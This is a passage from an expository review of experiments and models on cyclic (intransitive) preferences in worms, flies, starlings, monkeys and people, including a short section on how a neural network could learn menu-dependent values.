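The retest rules out lasting differences between worms, but not a ranking that changes from moment to moment within each worm. Another of the team's experiments makes that unlikely. With buffer as the third option, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the buffer, the ratio reversed, although only about 10% of the worms went to trimethylthiazole. Diacetyl's share also rose above half, higher than when the dish held only diacetyl and isoamyl alcohol. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option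 can't increase the share choosing an existing one. No fixed mixture of rankings can violate it, because a worm that ranks diacetyl first among three smells must also rank it above isoamyl alcohol when there are only two. The third smell must therefore have changed how the worms responded to the others.

The researchers found that this interference works in one direction. They spread a background of one smell through the dish and measured how strongly another attracted the worms. A little diacetyl weakened the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole, and a moderate amount made it repel them. A background of trimethylthiazole had no such effect on diacetyl, but it had a milder effect on isoamyl alcohol. Trimethylthiazole therefore loses to diacetyl but beats isoamyl alcohol, even though isoamyl alcohol is more attractive on its own.

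The team traced the effect of diacetyl to a single pair of sensory neurons, known as AWA:

1. Trimethylthiazole activates AWA, which draws the worm towards the smell. Other neurons produce a weak repulsion, but AWA normally outweighs it.
2. Diacetyl acts on AWA through a receptor of its own and reduces the neurons' response to trimethylthiazole.
3. The repulsion then prevails, and the worm turns away from trimethylthiazole.

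Experiments with mutants support this account. Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even with no diacetyl in the dish. Worms that lacked only the diacetyl receptor still approached trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was present. The account does not fully explain why worms remained just as attracted to diacetyl even though trimethylthiazole also weakened AWA's response to it. A second pair of neurons, AWC, also helps guide worms to diacetyl and may compensate.

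This mechanism does not depend on future food, unlike the cycles in the foraging models. The worms had all gone without food for about an hour, so differences in hunger are an unlikely cause. The cycle looks more like a by-product of using the same neurons for several smells, which fits the finding that violations of transitivity were more common in triples of smells alone than in triples that included a salt. Sharing neurons may well be efficient for an animal that has only 302 of them, but the experiment did not measure whether it helps worms find food. The paper also notes that its doses may not match those worms encounter in nature.

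### Experiments that found a single order

Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, tested how male flies chose among females from ten inbred strains. They put a male with two females from different strains and recorded which one he mated with, using at least ten males for each of the 45 pairs of strains. Ten strains make 120 triples, and random choice would produce cycles in about a quarter of them. They found cycles in 5% of triples in each of two runs with one stock of males, in 1% with a second stock, and in none when the males were blind or in the dark.

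Even the 5% may overstate the inconsistency. Regenwetter and colleagues warn against judging intransitivity by counting cycles, because one reversed preference can create a single cycle or a hundred, depending on how far apart the two options are in the ranking. Among ten strains, a single win over a strain seven places higher would make six of the 120 triples cyclic, or 5%.

The males' ranking of the strains also seems to benefit them, since the strains they mated with most tended to produce more offspring. This holds only if one fertile but unattractive strain is left out, and it may depend as much on the females as on the males. When Arbuthnott and colleagues corrected for how readily each strain mated, 88% of triples were still transitive, but the males' preferences no longer matched the number of offspring. Each male chose only once, so the ranking is a population average. But unrelated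 stocks of males agreed closely, so individual males are unlikely to have ranked the strains very differently from one another.

Starlings also choose consistently. In *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik trained some birds on five options with different delays to food and others on six options with different chances of food. The birds' choices satisfied even strong stochastic transitivity. In the earlier *Rationality in risk-sensitive foraging choices by starlings*, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik found consistent preferences when the options differed in risk. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reported a similar result for mice choosing between rewards that differed in either volume or probability.

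These tests were easier to pass than those given to the bees, which had to weigh depth against sugar water, and the jays, which had to weigh raisins against danger. If options differ only in delay, an animal that compares them one attribute at a time will make the same choices as an animal that gives each option a fixed value. Consistent choices between short and long delays are therefore weak evidence against the kind of cycle that Shafir reported. The fruit flies are a better counterexample, because the females differed in many ways at once.

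Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* that worms choose food as if maximizing utility, which seems at first to contradict the experiment with smells. Their test comes from economics. Suppose a shopper buys basket X when basket Y costs no more, and on another day buys Y when X is cheaper. No utility function can explain both purchases if the shopper always prefers more to less.

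The team held each worm at the boundary between two streams of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other. The worm could move its head between them, and electrodes recorded each pumping movement of its throat. Diluting a stream worked like raising its price, because the worm got fewer bacteria from each pump. The team tested about 200 worms, each at only one of seven price combinations, and found no contradictions in the average choices of either trained or untrained worms.

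This test was easy to pass. Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms choosing at random would have passed it 87% of the time. Random choosers would pass a stricter test with eleven combinations only 6% of the time. The team did not run the stricter test, but they predicted from their data that real worms would pass it with a probability of at least 98%. The experiment also involved only two foods, so it could not have revealed a cycle among three. Worms may well trade off two foods consistently and still choose in a cycle among three smells that interfere with one another.

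### Hungry monkeys choose more consistently

An animal with a stable ranking can still produce cycles if it sometimes chooses against that ranking. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (Yamada, 2017) tested whether such lapses depend on hunger. Six marmosets chose between banana, apple, sweet potato, white bread and steamed cake. Each monkey made two choices for every pair of foods in each of three conditions: after its midday meal, just before the midday meal, and just before the midday meal on days without breakfast.

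Cycles made up 15.8% of the possible triples when the monkeys had just eaten and 15.4% when they had not yet had their midday meal, but only 5.4% when they had also missed breakfast. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if hunger had no effect. Hungry monkeys chose the food they preferred more reliably, but their favourite foods did not change detectably.

Most of these cycles therefore look like lapses rather than circular tastes. With only two choices per pair, a single lapse can be enough to create a cycle. Hungry monkeys may have chosen more consistently because they had more to lose from a poor choice. Yamada also suggests that well-fed monkeys may have been sampling other foods again. In that case, occasionally choosing a less preferred food could be useful, even though it makes the monkey look inconsistent.

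### How a third option can change an animal's diet

Hunger can also confound experiments on other questions. Biologists have often tested whether a decoy, an inferior third option, changes an animal's preference between two others. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002) reported such effects in both species, and Bateson describes a similar one in hummingbirds. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that decoys might sometimes work by changing how much the animals eat. Their experiments with starlings tested regularity and related principles, not cycles, but the same problem can affect tests for cycles.

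The starlings pecked coloured keys to obtain food after a delay, with a pause of 60 seconds before the next trial. The researchers used two main options and two decoys:

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per second, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, slow | 5 | 10 s | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| Small, quick | 2 | 4 s | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| Rich decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 0.063 |
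| Lean decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.016 |

The two decoys are equally poor if we count only the delay, which strongly influences what starlings prefer. But they differ greatly in how much food they provide over a whole session, because the pause takes up most of the time. A starling trained with the rich decoy therefore eats more than one trained with the lean decoy. If its preference between the two main options then changes, either the comparison with the decoy or the extra food could be the cause.

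The team ran three versions of the experiment to separate these explanations. Every bird went through a high-intake and a low-intake treatment of 20 sessions each, and the team analysed the last five sessions of each treatment. The first version had no decoys, and the birds instead received free food that imitated each decoy's effect on their intake. The second version included the decoys and let intake differ between treatments. The third also included the decoys, but the team used extra feeding to make intake the same in both treatments.

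| Version | Birds | Change in preference between treatments |
|---|---|---|
| No decoy, free food | 10 | F = 12.1, p < 0.008 |
| Decoy, intake free to differ | 6 | F = 7.4, p = 0.06 |
| Decoy, intake equalized | 6 | F = 0.2, p = 0.68 |

F is the ratio of the variation between treatments to the unexplained variation in the birds' choices, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments had no effect. In the first two versions, the birds favoured the large, slow option more strongly when they were eating less. This shift disappeared when the researchers equalized how much the birds ate.

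The direction of the shift also suggests that food caused it. Psychological theories of decoys predict that the rich decoy will make the large, slow option more attractive, because that option gives as much food as the decoy in half the time. The starlings instead liked the large, slow option more when they trained with the lean decoy.

To test regularity, the team offered the birds the two main options, sometimes alone and sometimes with the decoy. They first compared two-option choices from the low-intake treatment with three-option choices from the high-intake treatment. The birds chose the small, quick option more often when the decoy was available (p = 0.049), an apparent violation of regularity. When the team compared two-option and three-option choices within the same treatment, where the birds had been eating at the same rate, they found no significant difference. The detectable effect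 therefore came from having eaten from the decoy rather than from seeing it at the moment of choice.

The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because each decoy group had only six birds. The effect of the decoys on two-option choices narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, and a group of six could easily fail to show a modest but real effect. One group showed a shift and the other did not, but the two groups may not have differed significantly from each other. Stronger evidence comes from the version without decoys, where food alone changed the preference, and from the timing. When intake could differ, the preference for the large, slow option grew faster over a session in the low-intake treatment (p = 0.006), as it should if the difference in food eaten was building up. When intake was equalized, the growth in preference did not differ significantly between treatments.

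Schuck-Paim and colleagues show that hunger could explain inconsistent choices in earlier experiments, though they do not claim that it explains every inconsistency in animals. In another study of gray jays, one group had collected about 62 raisins before the critical choice and the other about 25. The second group was more willing to go deep into a tube for a larger reward, as one would expect of birds with less food stored. Hunger during learning can also affect choices, because starlings can remember an option as better if they were hungry when they learned about it.

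### How common cycles appear to be

Genuine cycles in animals appear to be rare. Among the experiments described here, only the one with worms and smells found a repeatable cycle that neither hunger nor a mixture of rankings can easily explain. The researchers had to search thousands of triples to find it. In their more reliable data, 3% of triples were cycles. This is probably the best estimate available for any species, though they caution that it depends heavily on the substances tested. It also cannot be applied to other animals, or even to other choices that worms make.

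The results from bees and jays suggest that a minority of individuals may choose in cycles when they have to weigh one attribute against another. To confirm this, an experimenter would need many choices from each animal, with its food intake held constant across pairs of options. None of the experiments that found possible cycles measured whether the animals benefited from choosing this way, so the results do not show that intransitive choice is adaptive in the way the foraging models describe.

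## Values learned in one state and used in another

In the decoy experiments of Schuck-Paim and colleagues, the birds' recent intake changed how they chose. Starlings also overvalue a food they learned about while hungry, but this distortion arises during learning and stays in memory. If distorted memories could produce cyclic preferences, any animal or program that learns from reward could easily come to choose intransitively. The distortion is well established, but whether it can produce a cycle depends on how the learner stores what it has learned.

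### A preference for what was eaten when hungry

Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, trained twelve wild-caught starlings to peck two keys of different colours. One key appeared only when the birds were hungry, and the other only after they had eaten. Both keys gave identical food, and each bird earned food equally often from each. When the two keys later appeared together, the birds significantly preferred the one they had used when hungry.

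The food was the same, so it cannot explain this preference. Marsh and colleagues suggest that an animal may value an option by how much it improved the animal's prospects at the time. A few pellets help a hungry bird more than a full one, so the hungry bird remembers them as more valuable. Biologists call it state-dependent valuation when an animal uses the benefit it felt in one state to choose in another.

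Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005), in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, measured how much extra delay starlings would accept to use a key they had learned about while hungry. That key gave food after 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment, while the key they had used after eating always gave food after 10 seconds. With equal delays, the birds strongly preferred the key from their hungry sessions. The preference weakened as that key's delay grew, and at 17.5 seconds they were indifferent, so learning while hungry had offset about 7.5 seconds of extra waiting.

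Starlings peck fastest around the time they expect food, so the timing of their pecking shows how long they expect a key to take. Pompilio and Kacelnik found that the birds knew the delays of both keys yet were willing to choose the slower one.

*Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), a University of Oxford announcement, describes a similar effect in locusts. Lorena Pompilio, Alex Kacelnik and Spence Behmer gave hungry locusts peppermint-flavoured grass, and gave the same locusts lemon-flavoured grass when they were less hungry. The locusts later behaved as if peppermint were better. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the preference reversed, so a built-in liking for peppermint could not explain the result.

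*Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews these experiments and others on pigeons and fish. Across the studies, an animal's state when it learned about an option affected its preference, but its state when it chose did not. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) describes the fish experiment in detail. Eleven fish found food in one arm of a Y-shaped maze when hungry and in the other arm when nearly full. During training, a barrier blocked the arm without food. With both arms open, the fish favoured the arm from their hungry sessions whether or not they were hungry during the test.

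Effort can have the same effect as hunger. In one of the starling experiments that Kacelnik and colleagues review, birds learned three signals for food, each of which normally followed a different number of flights. The researchers then offered the signals in pairs, with no flying required. The birds preferred the signals that had normally followed more flights. These preferences are odd, since all three signals now led to the same food for the same effort, but they follow a single order, from the most flights to the fewest.

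### Options learned beside better or worse ones

An option's value in memory also depends on what else was available when the animal learned about it. Pompilio and Kacelnik (2010), in *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice*, trained starlings in two contexts. In one, option A delivered food after 5 seconds and option B after 10 seconds. In the other, C delivered food after 10 seconds and D after 20 seconds. The birds met the options one at a time, so they made no choices during training. A second version of the experiment lengthened the delays for C and D to 14 and 28 seconds.

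| Test | Delay to food | Position in its training context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | 10 s or 10 s | Worse or better | Preferred C |
| A or C | 5 s or 10 s | Better or better | Preferred A |
| B or C, second version | 10 s or 14 s | Worse or better | Indifferent |

The birds responded both to an option's delay and to how it had compared with the other option in its context. In the last test, these two influences roughly cancelled out. When the birds had encountered the 10-second and 14-second options in the same context, they preferred the shorter delay.

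Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, repeated the first two tests with seven birds. The birds chose C over B 69.7% of the time, although both took 10 seconds, and A over C about 80% of the time. Hunger probably doesn't explain these choices, because the researchers adjusted the pauses between trials so that both contexts supplied food at the same rate.

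Cuttlefish normally choose two shrimps over one, but they can come to prefer less food. In *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, Kuo and Chiao (2020) first had them choose one shrimp over none six times in a row, with a small reward each time. The cuttlefish then chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Cuttlefish that ate six small shrimps without making any choices still preferred two, so being full does not explain the change. Bees may keep even less information. *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options* reports that bees comparing options from different settings use only each option's remembered rank. People can also learn relative values of this kind.

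An animal may know how long each option takes and still let a comparison override that knowledge. Freidin and Kacelnik (2011) argue in *Rational Choice, Context Dependence, and the Value of Information in European Starlings* that the comparison is irrelevant only in the laboratory. In the wild, starlings probing for grubs mostly decide whether to dig for a single item or walk on, like the foragers that Latty described, and the right decision depends on how good the rest of the area is.

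Their experiment tested both kinds of decision in eight starlings. Every option gave two pellets, after a delay of 3 seconds (A) or 8 seconds (B) in one context and 13 seconds (C) or 35 seconds (D) in the other. On some trials a bird could reject the option and move on to the next trial, which simulated walking on.

If each option turns up half the time and a search takes 2 seconds, a bird that accepts everything in the first context earns 2 pellets per 7.5 seconds, or 0.267 pellets per second. A bird that accepts only A earns 1 pellet per 3.5 seconds, or 0.286 per second. In the second context, accepting everything earns 0.077 per second and accepting only C earns 0.118. Averaged over both contexts, a bird that accepts only A and C earns about 17% more than one that accepts everything. The birds should therefore reject B and accept C, even though B is better when the two are compared directly.

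In one condition, a coloured light told the birds which context they were in. The light made them more likely to reject B and more likely to accept C, both of which increase their intake. But when B and C appeared together, the birds correctly preferred B without the light and had no significant preference with it. Freidin and Kacelnik conclude that the memory for context is probably beneficial in nature, where decisions about single items should be much more common than choices between items, but they add that nobody has measured how common each kind is for any species.

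The best policy in this experiment also contains a cycle if we treat "keep searching" as one option. The bird should keep searching rather than take B, take B rather than C, and take C rather than keep searching. As with the forager in the worked example, the cycle disappears once we distinguish searching in a rich place from searching in a poor one.

### A simulated rule and its simpler rivals

These experiments show that hunger distorts learned values, but they don't show that the distortion is useful. Kacelnik and colleagues think it probably is, because in nature the food an animal finds when hungry benefits it more. The Oxford announcement left open the possibility that the bias harms animals and evolution could not produce a better mechanism.

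John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston tested the idea in a 2012 simulation. Their simulated animals had to survive a winter in which conditions changed slowly between rich and poor. As Fawcett and colleagues explain, the best food to choose depended on the current conditions, which the animals could not see. An animal's energy reserves were a clue to those conditions, since low reserves suggest that food has been scarce.

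Each simulated animal stored a value for each option. Whenever it ate, the value of the option it had chosen moved towards a perceived reward:

perceived reward = u × exp(k(r − 5))

Here u is the amount of food gained, r is the animal's reserves, and k sets how strongly hunger affects learning. Hunger has no effect if k is zero, and the same food counts for more at low reserves if k is negative. The best value of k was −0.2, which makes one unit of food count as 2.23 when reserves are at 1, as 1 when they are at 5, and as 0.45 when they are at 9.

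An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose a risky food gives 3 units in rich times and 0.5 in poor times, while a safe food always gives 1.5. If the two conditions are equally common, the risky food gives more on average, 1.75 units against 1.5. Suppose also that the animal's reserves are at 8 in rich times and 2 in poor times. With k at −0.2, the average perceived reward is 1.28 for the risky food and 1.78 for the safe one. The animal therefore prefers the safe food, and so gets less in rich times but more when it is closest to starving. Fawcett and colleagues say selection favours the bias because the right choice matters most for survival when conditions are poor.

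But an animal that needs to play safe could simply play safe. Halpern and Seeman (2017), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, compared the learned rule with simpler strategies in the same simulated environment:

| Strategy | Winters survived |
|---|---|
| Learned values weighted by hunger | Just under 80% |
| Two-state automaton | Over 85% |
| Always choose the safe option | About 91% |

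A two-state automaton remembers only which of two internal states it is in. Both the automaton and the fixed strategy need less memory than the learned rule, and more animals survived with either one. Under other settings, survival with the learned rule fell to about 5%.

This reply weakens the claim that natural selection would produce the learned rule in that environment. The 2012 simulation found the best setting of k for animals that already learned values this way, but it did not show that they should learn this way at all. Halpern and Seeman argue that anyone who calls state-dependent valuation adaptive has to show that it is in some sense better than the simple strategies. Waksberg's model of irregular choice had the same gap, since the optimal rule was never among the competitors.

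Simple strategies such as "always choose the safe option" have the advantage of knowing which option is safe, which a real animal may not know. Halpern and Seeman discuss what the learned rule might offer an animal without that knowledge. A young bird that meets two unfamiliar berries, for example, has to learn about them before it can choose the safe one. A hybrid strategy might then do well, in which the bird uses experience to identify the safe berry and a simple rule to decide when to eat it. The survival figures apply to cases where the animal already knows which option is safe, so they do not show how the learned rule would compare with such a hybrid.

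### When the bias should fade

Halpern and Seeman also report Kacelnik's remark that the bias fades. Under the 2012 rule, it would fade if an animal continued to eat both foods at the same level of reserves, because each food's value would move towards the same perceived reward. The bias can last only if each food remains tied to a different level of hunger, or if the animal stops learning.

Van Swieten and Bogacz reach a similar conclusion with a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain regions involved in learning and choosing actions. They define motivation, m, as the gap between how much of a resource an animal wants and how much it has. In the simplest version of the model, a reward of size r is worth about m × r. The animal keeps an estimate V of the reward and updates it in proportion to m²(r − V). They set m to 2 for a hungry animal and 0.2 for one that is nearly full, so the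 hungry animal learns a hundred times faster from the same error.

In this simplest version, both estimates would eventually reach the true reward, so the preference comes from having learned too little about the food eaten when full. The more detailed versions learn the benefits and drawbacks of an action separately, and they reproduced the preference of the eleven fish. The bias arises in those versions when the learner encounters each option at only one level of hunger. Once it has encountered an option at several levels, it can estimate the option's value at each.

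An alternative is Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning that stores a value for each action in each state. If the state includes hunger, the program can keep separate values for "this food when hungry" and "this food when full". Van Swieten and Bogacz divided hunger into either 4 or 10 levels and found that Q-learning estimated the values well but took significantly more trials than their own model. Using more levels allows finer distinctions but slows learning, because the program has to learn each value from fewer examples.

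### One value for each option cannot produce a cycle

None of these biases is enough to produce a cycle. If a learner stores one number for each option and always picks the option with the higher number, those numbers work like a utility function, and its choices cannot form a cycle no matter how hunger, effort or context distorted the numbers. The learner may rank a slow food above a fast one, as the starlings did, but it still has a ranking. Hunger at the time of choice does not change that ranking if it multiplies every value by the same positive amount.

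A cycle becomes possible if the learner stores a separate value for each option on each menu. Take three foods, A, B and C, that each give 1 unit. A unit feels like 2 to a hungry animal and 1 to a sated one. The animal learns about the foods in three contexts, each with only two of them, and its hunger differs between the two foods in each context:

| Foods in the context | Eaten when hungry | Eaten when sated | Values stored for this pair | Choice |
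|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B} | A | B | A = 2, B = 1 | A |
| {B,C} | B | C | B = 2, C = 1 | B |
| {C,A} | C | A | C = 2, A = 1 | C |

An animal that stores values per pair will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even if it is equally hungry at each choice. An animal that stores one value per food will average everything it has learned about that food. It ate each food equally often when hungry and when sated, so all three values are 1.5 and it has no preference.

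If the contexts are not equally common, the second animal will prefer some foods to others, but its preferences will not cycle. Suppose it spends three times as long in {A,B} as in each of the other contexts. Then A averages 1.75, C 1.5 and B 1.25, so the animal ranks the foods in the order A, C, B even though they are identical.

Storing a separate value for each food in each pair does the animal no harm in the original example, because the foods are the same. But if A gives 1.5 units, the animal remembers C as 2 and A as 1.5 in {C,A}, so it still picks C and loses half a unit each time. The other two choices also stay the same, so the cycle remains. An animal with one value per food would store 2.25 for A and 1.5 for each of the others, and would correctly choose A. In the foraging worlds described earlier, however, the best policy is a cycle, which an animal with one value per food could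 not learn. Separate values are therefore useful when the menu predicts what a choice will bring, but can lead to worse choices when the menu only happened to coincide with the animal's hunger during learning.

### Two ways to be misled by a test

An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the animal with one value per food has cyclic preferences. Suppose the animal forgets old experience quickly, and the experimenter tests each pair straight after training on it. After training on {A,B}, the animal values A at about 2 and B at about 1, so it picks A. Training on {B,C} then raises B to 2 and sets C at 1, so it picks B. Training on {C,A} raises C to 2 and lowers A to 1, so it picks C. These choices look like a cycle because the animal's memory changed between tests, much as the adviser's location did. Testing all three pairs at the end would show no cycle, because A is then at 1 and B and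 C are both at 2.

The other complication concerns how the learner turns values into choices. Kacelnik and colleagues argue that a starling does not really compare two options. Each option triggers a response after some delay, and the bird takes whichever option triggers a response first. These response times vary from trial to trial, so each option has a whole distribution of them instead of a single number. Races of this kind can produce a cycle. Imagine that the response times for three options, in seconds, are equally likely to be:

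- A: 1, 6 or 8
- B: 2, 4 or 9
- C: 3, 5 or 7

All three average 5 seconds. But A is faster than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B is faster than C in five of nine, and C is faster than A in five of nine. The bird would choose in a cycle, with each preference at about 56%, although it learned about each option separately and the menu had no influence on the response times. So the rule that one stored value cannot produce a cycle applies only to a single number, or to numbers with the same random variation added to each. There is no sign that real starlings have response times like these. In the experiments with delays and probabilities described earlier, their choices satisfied even strong stochastic transitivity.

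### What starlings seem to store

Several findings suggest that starlings keep a value for each option and don't recalculate it for each menu. Vasconcelos and colleagues used the birds' response times to single options to predict their choices between pairs. For the two options with equal delays, they predicted that the birds would choose C 70.3% of the time, and the birds chose it 69.7% of the time. The predictions were less accurate for A and C, with 62% predicted for A and about 80% observed, but they correctly showed that the birds would prefer A. If an option's value depended heavily on the alternatives, responses to single options should predict choices poorly.

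In Freidin and Kacelnik's experiment, the birds' preference between B and C did not differ significantly between the two testing contexts either. The bias therefore seems to come from what the birds remembered about each option rather than from where they were when they chose. But with only eight birds, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of place.

If starlings store one value per option, their biases are a poor explanation for cycles in animals. But none of these studies arranged hunger in the circular way needed to distinguish the two kinds of memory. An experimenter could train starlings on three keys in the three contexts of the example, then offer all three pairs at the same level of hunger. Birds that store one value per key should be indifferent, while birds that store a separate value for each context should cycle.

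### How a neural network could store values for each menu

Artificial agents don't necessarily share the starlings' limits. If a neural network scores each option without information about the alternatives, and the program picks the highest score, its choices follow a ranking. If the network receives the whole menu as input, its score for A can depend on whether B or C is also there. The network can represent these differences with its existing parameters, without a separate memory for every pair. For ten options, a full table would need 90 values instead of 10, two for each of the 45 pairs.

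Training could also push a network towards the cycle in the hunger example. Suppose a developer trains it to predict the reward from each food, which is 2 if the agent is hungry and 1 if it is sated. A network that receives the menu as input, but not the agent's hunger, can predict every reward perfectly by learning a separate value for each food in each pair. If it gave every food a value of 1.5 instead, every prediction would be wrong by 0.5. An agent that chose the food with the higher pair-specific value would produce the cycle.

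If the network also receives the agent's hunger level as input, it can fit the training data perfectly in another way, by predicting 2 when the agent is hungry and 1 when it is sated, whatever the food. An agent with this solution has no preference among the three foods, so its choices do not cycle. Because both solutions fit the training data, success in training would not show which one the network had learned. To find out, the developer would have to offer the agent two foods at the same level of hunger, a situation that never occurred in training.

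## Experiments on people: noisy computation and relative values

A neural network that receives the whole menu can score an option differently depending on what appears beside it, which is enough to produce a cycle. People seem to do something similar when they compare options one attribute at a time. They also learn relative values, much as starlings do, but this leads them to rank options wrongly without choosing in a cycle.

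### Discounting the weaker value

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, explain cyclic choices in people by a process they call selective integration. A person compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each option. On each attribute, the person underweights the weaker value, as if multiplying it by 1 − w. The person adds the values correctly if w is 0 and ignores the weaker value if w is 1.

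Their example has three holidays, scored on three equally important attributes:

| Attribute | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Expense (higher is cheaper) | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Culture | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 45 |

When the person compares holidays A and B, A wins on weather and expense, so they discount only its 10 for culture, giving a total of 45 − 10w. B loses on those two attributes, worth 15 and 10, so its total is 45 − 25w. A therefore leads by 15w. By the same calculation, B leads C by 15w and C leads A by 15w, so any discount produces a cycle among three equally good holidays. The cycle is possible because A's total depends on which holiday it is compared with. One stored value per option could not produce a cycle.

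The discount can also make someone choose a worse option. If we raise each of B's scores by 3, its total becomes 54, a fifth more than A's, but A still scores higher on two attributes. Anyone with w above about 0.43 will choose A.

A third option can change the result as well. Suppose Bali scores 35 for weather and 15 for expense, while Berlin scores 10 and 30. Someone who ignores the weaker value on each attribute gives Bali 35 and Berlin 30, and chooses Bali. If Dresden is added, with 5 and 25, and the person ignores only the worst value on each attribute, Berlin's weather score counts because Dresden's is worse. Berlin then gets 40 and Bali still gets 35. Adding Dresden, which is worse than Berlin on both attributes, switches the choice from Bali to Berlin and so violates regularity.

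### Choosing between streams of bars

To test this account, Tsetsos and colleagues needed a task with a correct answer. In their first experiment, 28 people watched two streams of bars side by side, with a new pair every 400 milliseconds for nine pairs. They were then asked to choose the stream with the higher average, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. In some trials, mixed in with the ordinary ones, the two averages were equal but one stream had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. The researchers built these streams in sets of three that formed a circle, like the holidays.

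People chose the frequent winner 61%, 63% and 62% of the time in the three kinds of pair. The preference was statistically significant in 17 of the 28 individuals. They received no feedback on these trials, so they can't have learned the preference from rewards there.

People would show the same preference if they simply counted wins, but two other results are evidence against that explanation. When the researchers raised every bar in one stream by six pixels, people tended to choose the raised stream even if it was the frequent loser, though they were more accurate if it was the frequent winner. People also favoured streams that varied more. Their accuracy was 23 percentage points higher when the better stream was the more variable one than when it was the steadier one. Selective integration predicts this because it gives an option with scores of 20 and 10 a total of 30 − 10w, and an option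 with two scores of 15 a total of 30 − 15w. Each option wins once, so someone counting wins would be indifferent.

The discount also does not seem to be a shortcut people take when they are short of time. In a second experiment, with 17 people, slowing the bars to one pair per second left the effect about the same. In a third, with 27 people, the effect was larger for streams of twelve pairs than for streams of six.

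These experiments could not establish a cycle in any one person, because nobody saw the same pair of streams repeatedly. A fourth experiment tested for cycles in each of 21 people. The bars now represented the intelligence, motivation and experience of job candidates, and most participants compared each pair from the same three candidates 162 times. Eleven of the 21 significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, ten by cycling in the predicted direction and one by cycling in the opposite direction.

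### Could a shifting ranking explain the bars?

Only three of the eleven also failed a stricter test. It uses the minimum for P(A,C) that we applied to the adviser and the jays, P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1. Three participants show how differently people can fare on the two tests:

| Participant | A over B | B over C | A over C | Minimum for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80% | 81% | 18% | 61% |
| 5 | 70% | 69% | 31% | 39% |
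| 1 | 65% | 62% | 42% | 27% |

Participants 1, 5 and 9 all significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Participant 9 fell so far below the minimum that no fixed mixture of rankings can explain the choices. Participant 5 fell slightly below it, but sampling error could account for the gap. Participant 1 was above it and, like the adviser, could have had an ordinary ranking that changed from trial to trial.

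Regenwetter and colleagues argue that, for this reason, violations of weak stochastic transitivity should never be taken as proof of intransitive preferences. Tsetsos and colleagues answer that the adviser had a reason to change her ranking, but people judging bars on a screen have no obvious one. The researchers also mixed the pairs at random, so there was no reason for people's rankings to differ systematically from pair to pair, whereas the forager's did in its three worlds.

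Memory is the one plausible source of changing rankings. People gave more weight to the bars they saw last, and the order of the attributes varied. Someone who remembered only the last attribute would rank the holidays A > B > C when weather came last, C > A > B when expense came last, and B > C > A when culture came last. Over many trials, this person would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, the same rates as the adviser's.

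Tsetsos and colleagues therefore simulated each participant's choices using their estimated forgetting and noise but no discount. The simulated choices stayed close to 50%. For the two participants whose forgetting should have had the largest effect, significant violations appeared in 3.2% and 0.15% of 2,000 simulated sessions, below the 5% that the test allows by chance. They also report that the strength of participants' preference for frequent winners correlated with the estimated discount but not with the estimated forgetting. However, they estimated the discount from the same choices, which weakens this evidence.

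Clintin Davis-Stober, Regenwetter and others made the objection in a letter to the journal. According to *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016), the letter claimed that the effect came from combining different types of trial, and that a model in which each option's value is independent of its competitors might fit the data. Tsetsos and colleagues call the letter's analysis misleading and stand by their findings.

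The experiment seems to have established that three people chose in cycles and that several more probably did. For the others, whether the results show cycles depends on how plausible it is that someone's ranking of three sets of bars changes from one trial to the next. The options in these cycles were equally good, so the participants lost nothing by choosing this way. In other trials, the same bias made people less accurate when the frequent loser was the better stream.

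### Cycles in choices between gambles

The longest dispute about cycles in human choice concerns a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated it with five gambles in 2007 dollars, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. The chances of winning neighbouring gambles differ by only 1 in 24, so a person might ignore that difference and take the larger prize. The chances for the two extreme gambles differ by 4 in 24, so the same person might take the better chance, which would complete a cycle.

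Tversky screened 18 students for this pattern, tested the eight who showed it, and reported that five of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024, *Violations of transitive preference*). In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in his statistical test, and only one violation remained significant after they corrected it. Ranyard and colleagues put the number at three, using more accurate methods developed since.

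On the stricter test, Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight students. They then tested 18 people, without screening them, on three sets of gambles each. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices showed significant violations, both from the same person. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms in 54 attempts on average.

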